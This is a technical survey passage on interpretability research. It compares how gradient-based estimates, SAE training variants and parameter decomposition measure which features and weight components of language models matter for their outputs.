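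With steps as large as the feature's maximum activation, the gradient still had the correct sign for 95–98% of the features that a statistical method had selected. It was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of them, depending on the model, and for 65–74% at five times the maximum activation. This test is easier for the gradient to pass than a removal, which goes in only one direction, because taking the difference between forward and backward steps cancels the curvature term in Taylor's theorem.

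Guo and colleagues removed sets of features and then scaled the change down. In all four models, the gradient estimate's error shrank roughly with the square of the change, as expected if the estimate is missing a curvature term.

### Activations and slopes that vary together

Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, while removal takes away whatever activation the feature has. The average first-order effect of a removal therefore has two parts. Writing $z$ for the feature's activation and $\Gamma$ for the slope of the log-probability along its direction, at one token position,

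$$-\mathbb{E}[z\,\Gamma] = -\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] - \mathrm{cov}(z, \Gamma)$$

Multiplying the average activation by the average slope gives only the first part and omits the covariance, which can be large for features that rarely fire. If a feature is active with the same strength on 1% of prompts, the standard deviation of its activation is about ten times its mean. If the standard deviation of the slope equals its mean, a correlation of only 0.1 between activation and slope makes the covariance about as large as the first part.

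Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was the larger part for 52% of the selected features in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% in Gemma-2-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Including it reversed the sign of the average effect for 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of features in the same four models, respectively. In the removal test, predictions from each prompt's own gradient were more accurate than predictions from the average gradient of similar prompts in all four models. This is good evidence for multiplying activation and gradient at every token before summing the products.

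### Why activations alone cannot identify the effect

A probe with access to every token would avoid the blind spots in the removal test, but it still could not separate the effects of features that always activate together. Suppose features A and B always have the same activation, and the log-probability of the answer rises by 1 for each unit of that activation. The model might be using only A, only B, or both equally, and its activations and outputs would be the same on every natural prompt. But when both activations are 2, removing A lowers the log-probability by 2 if the model uses only A, by 0 if it uses only B, and by 1 if it uses both equally.

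Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Natural prompts show how the output responds to changes in the activations only along directions in which the activations vary. Adding a slope to the model's output function along any other direction leaves every observed activation and output unchanged, but the effect of moving the activations in that direction can then take any value, positive or negative. No correlation, statistical test or probe can distinguish these functions, because the data are identical for all of them. A backward pass can distinguish them because it uses the model's computation, not only its recorded outputs.

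In these experiments, each group of evaluation prompts had at most eleven members, so the observed activations varied in at most ten dimensions of a space with hundreds or thousands. For the typical feature, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering change lay outside those dimensions. Larger groups would cover more directions, so this figure is partly a result of the small group size. The practical consequence is still large. For the features chosen by the statistical method, the gradient's effect was typically only 3–5% of the slope that the probe assigned.

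### From one answer to the average loss

All three tests on SAE features use prompts with a known answer. Importance is an average over general text, and the accuracy of gradient estimates on individual predictions does not carry over to that average.

The calibrated example, in which a token follows 90% of the time as the model predicts, shows why. Its first-order estimates always have the right sign and a correlation of exactly 1 with the true savings, so they would do very well in a test like that of Guo and colleagues. Yet they average zero, while the feature saves 0.0586 nats on average. The error at each token is small compared with the effect at that token, but the average error is as large as the average saving.

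Integrated gradients can recover the average because it also uses slopes from states in which the feature is weaker. In this example, a single slope, computed in one forward and one backward pass with the feature at half strength, gives an average of 0.0548 nats, within 7% of the true saving. Estimating a whole dictionary in one pass requires halving every feature at the layer together, so the result includes their interactions.

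## Choosing and training features by estimated importance

Gradient estimates work best on prompts with a known answer, and many of their practical uses involve such prompts. Researchers use the estimates to pick features from a trained dictionary and to change which features a new dictionary learns.

### Picking features worth describing

A common way to interpret a feature is to have a language model describe it from the texts that activate it most. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reports a cost of about $0.0235 for writing and checking one description. A single prompt activates about 4,200 features in the dictionary the paper uses for Llama-3.2-1B, so describing them all would cost about $98, compared with $1.18 for 50.

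Their dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that stands in for the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and writes a vector to several later ones, so its estimated effect is a sum over the places it writes to:

$$S_i(t) = \sum_s \Delta f_i(t)\,\big(d_i^{(s)} \cdot \nabla_{x_s(t)}\, m\big)$$

Here $\Delta f_i(t)$ is the difference between the feature's activation on the original prompt and on an altered one, $d_i^{(s)}$ is the vector the feature writes at layer $s$, and $m$ is a metric such as the gap between the logits of two names. Chen and colleagues call this method, which applies attribution patching to transcoder features, feature attribution patching. For each prompt, they keep the $K$ feature occurrences (one feature at one token) with the largest absolute scores and run the transcoder version of the model with only those. They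 then measure the KL divergence between this version's prediction at the last token and the original model's.

The results below are for 2,000 prompts of the names task, and lower is better.

| Ranking | Llama-3.2-1B, K = 50 | K = 75 | K = 200 | Gemma-2-2B, K = 50 | K = 75 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.59 | – | 1.32 | 1.29 | – | 1.18 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | – | 1.22 | 0.81 | – | 0.76 |
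| Gradient | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, corrected for synergy | 1.22 | – | 0.85 | 0.82 | – | 0.52 |

With the correction, 50 occurrences do about as well as 75 without it, which reduces the work of describing one prompt's features by a third. The reduction may be smaller over a whole dataset, because the same features recur across prompts and each needs only one description. The occurrences kept for Llama across the 2,000 prompts came from only about 4,400 different features. Fifty occurrences don't fully account for the behavior with either version. With the correction, they recover 30% of Llama's logit gap between the two names, and 800 recover 76%.

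The correction is meant to catch features that work only as a pair, which first-order estimates treat as two weak features. Chen and colleagues define synergy as how much of the metric a pair recovers, minus what each feature recovers alone. If one feature recovers 0.05, another 0.10, and the two together 0.40, their synergy is 0.25. They pair each feature near the cutoff with eight features sampled from the top of the list, and raise its score if the median synergy is positive. In Llama, this led them to keep a feature that responds to tokens beginning with "J" and strengthens a later feature that detects given names. Negative synergy, a sign of redundancy, doesn't lower a score, so near-duplicates can still take up places on the list.

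The cutoff matters most when the list is short. At K = 100, the correction lowers the divergence by at most 0.01. By K = 200, the two rankings give the same results on the names task, presumably because both members of most pairs are on the list anyway.

Patching one feature at a time is conceptually simpler, and at K = 50 the plain gradient ranking did not beat it. The gradient ranking was worse on the names task in both models, and on a second task, involving Python docstrings, it tied in Llama and was worse by 0.01 in Gemma. But exact patching takes more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt. On average, only about 255 feature occurrences per prompt in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measured effect, so the order of the rest is effectively random. Chen and colleagues attribute the zero effects to redundancy between features. The gradient still usefully orders the features in the middle of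 the list, and by K = 200 it performs much better than exact patching.

### Strong features and influential features

Ranking features by activation takes the least compute, since it needs no backward pass. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared it with a gradient ranking on an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The model answered questions about a passage, and they kept only those it got right. For the gradient ranking, they scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to that activation, averaged over the input tokens. Then they set the highest- or lowest-scoring features to zero and counted how many answers stayed exactly right.

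| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Bottom 10 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

The gradient ranking is much better at finding features that the answer depends on, but the activation ranking is very slightly better at finding harmless ones. The second result is plausible because removing a weakly active feature barely moves the activation vector, whereas a small gradient score can belong to a strongly active feature whose slope happens to be near zero.

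Shu and colleagues also replaced the top features with those from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer that question instead. When they replaced ten features, it did so 8.0% of the time under the gradient ranking and 4.6% under the activation ranking. So the features a model needs to give an answer are usually not enough to make it give that answer to a different question.

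*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses the same kind of score to choose a layer instead of a feature. At each token, the SAE learns from the layer where the product of the residual stream vector and the gradient is largest after normalization. This first-order score isolated the relevant layer more precisely than two exact ablation measures did, although Nanda had found that linear estimates work badly for whole residual stream vectors. The choice depends only on which layer scores highest, so errors in the size of the estimates need not matter.

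### Putting the gradient into the training loss

A ranking can choose only among the features the SAE has learned, and ordinary SAE training ignores what the model does with the reconstruction. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, moved activations in random directions and found that the size of the move only weakly predicted the change in loss. Moves of the same size could differ in their effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction.

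In its April 2024 update, Anthropic proposed a training loss that takes the model's response into account. In the notation used here, it is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \big|f_i\,(d_i\cdot\nabla_x L)\big| \;+\; \beta\,\big|(x-\hat{x})\cdot\nabla_x L\big|$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and the penalty on activations. The third, the attribution sparsity penalty, sums the absolute first-order estimates for all the features at a token. It pushes the SAE to explain the effect on the loss with few features, just as the second term does for the activations. The rationale is that a feature both represents something about the input and acts on the output, so it should be sparse in both respects.

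The fourth term, the unexplained attribution penalty, is the absolute value of the first-order estimate of the reconstruction error's effect on the loss. Suppose the gradient is (−0.04, 0.03, 0), as in the earlier example. If the SAE misses a component of (0, 0, 2), the squared error is 4, but the fourth term is zero because the loss has no slope in that direction. If it misses (0.5, 0, 0), the squared error is 0.25, but the fourth term is 0.02. The term can also be zero for errors that do matter, such as (3, 4, 0), because their parts cancel. Since the gradient points in different directions at different tokens, the SAE can't rely on such cancellation everywhere.

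Both new terms take absolute values at each token, so they don't vanish in a trained model as the signed average does. But they depend on which token happened to come next. In the calibrated example, half of the feature's attribution penalty comes from the 10% of cases in which the favored token doesn't follow.

Anthropic briefly tried the loss on a one-layer transformer. At first glance the features seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but the team did not consider the trial conclusive. A one-layer model is also an easy setting for an ordinary SAE, because it has no later layers that could ignore some directions and amplify others.

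### Choosing active features by gradient

Olmo and colleagues found that putting gradients into the SAE's loss tended to make training unstable and expensive. Their gradient SAE keeps the ordinary reconstruction loss and changes the TopK step, which decides which features may be active at a token. It keeps the $k$ features with the largest values of

$$f_i + \beta\, f_i\,\big|d_i \cdot \nabla_x L\big|$$

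They set $\beta$ to 100,000. The average slopes they report for their SAEs are between 0.00002 and 0.00003, so the second part of the score is typically two or three times the first. A feature with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.00004 scores 10, so it ranks above a feature with an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.000005, which scores 6. Only the selected features receive updates, so training gradually favors directions that affect the loss.

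In GPT-2-small, with 32 active features per token, the gradient SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss slightly less than those of a TopK SAE. In the gradient SAE, 34% of features were inactive, compared with 43% in the TopK SAE. The clearest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations and measured how much the probability of the tokens it points to rose. The average rise was more than five times as large for gradient SAE features. The strongest features in the two SAEs were about equally strong, but fewer of the gradient SAE's features had no effect, which raised its average. Three human raters found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable.

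Steering with a large vector doesn't measure how much a feature reduces the loss, and Olmo and colleagues did not measure the effect of removing each feature. Their method computes the gradient from the loss on the actual next token, so the features active at a token depend on a token the model has not yet seen. That token isn't available while the model is generating text. Encoding any text also takes a backward pass, although Olmo and colleagues found no significant difference in the compute needed for training on the GPT-2 models.

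### Training through the rest of the model

End-to-end training avoids the linear approximation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) replaces the activations with the SAE's output and runs the rest of the frozen model. It trains the SAE to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, plus a sparsity penalty. The loss does not include the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. The gradient that updates the SAE's weights comes from the model's response to the whole reconstruction.

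They compared three SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2-small that cost the model similar amounts of loss:

| What the SAE learns to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal sparsity, end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably close the gap in loss.

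When the SAE was trained only to match the model's predictions, the activations at later layers were much further from the original ones, so it may produce the right output through computations that the model doesn't normally use. Its features also differed between random seeds, a problem that also affects the top of importance rankings. To address the first problem, the third SAE in the table was also trained to match later activations, and its errors in the later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE.

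Better reconstructions do not guarantee more important features. Olmo and colleagues note that individual features from end-to-end SAEs appear to influence the output less than those from ordinary SAEs, possibly because the end-to-end SAE exploits regions of activation space where the model's activations rarely fall. KL divergence measures the reconstruction as a whole, so training does not reward features for their individual effects on the output.

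Most of the extra computation may be avoidable. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains on reconstruction error alone for 475 million tokens, adds the KL term only for the last 25 million, and argues that this is enough.

### From gradients to learned masks

Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of its activations. The goal is to find components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Deciding which components an input needs again means estimating importance, and the way the method does this has changed.

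In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate each component's first-order effect on the output for each input. They kept the top $k$ components and trained their sum to reproduce the original output. This worked on toy models with known mechanisms, but it was very sensitive to its settings. They suspected the attributions partly caused this, since gradients become unreliable when they are small, as with a saturated softmax. They suggested using integrated gradients or learned masks instead.

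Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) took up the second suggestion in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their components are rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A small network predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. During training, they multiply each component by a random number between $g$ and 1 and require the output to stay the same. A component with $g = 1$ is therefore never weakened, while one with $g = 0$ can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes every $g$ down, so $g$ stays high only where randomly weakening the component would change the output.

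This handles redundancy, where gradients and single removals both fail. If both of the redundant Arabic features had $g = 0$, some random draws would weaken both at once and change the output, so training has to raise $g$ for at least one of them.

The new method recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model tried, including two on which the gradient version struggled. This is only indirect evidence against gradients, because besides dropping the attributions, the new method uses much smaller components and doesn't require fixing $k$ in advance.

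*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, an average of 205 of which are important at each token. Random draws rarely include the combination of permitted weakenings that changes the output most, so the method also searches for it with gradient ascent.

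They show why this matters with the sentence "The princess lost her crown", in which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of components that preserves this prediction when the others are reduced to their learned importances, and found six. Running those raised the probability to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 when an optimizer chose how much of the other components to leave in. A set of 150 components, chosen with the optimizer working against it, still gave "her" 0.443. Tests like the one in *PIE* run a model on the selected features alone, so they check only one setting of the other features. A good score shows that the selected features are enough in that setting, but the others may still matter in the full model.

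The learned importances are not robust to every attack either. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to trace how one component influences another. They multiply the gradient between the two by the first component's activation and importance, and they warn that this underestimates effects that pass through a saturated softmax.

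Causal importance also differs from loss saved because it measures how far a component can be weakened without changing the model's predictions. A component that makes predictions worse can therefore score as high as one that improves them. The values are not in units of loss, and most are close to 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest predicting the level of accuracy at which each component becomes necessary, which would give a graded ranking.
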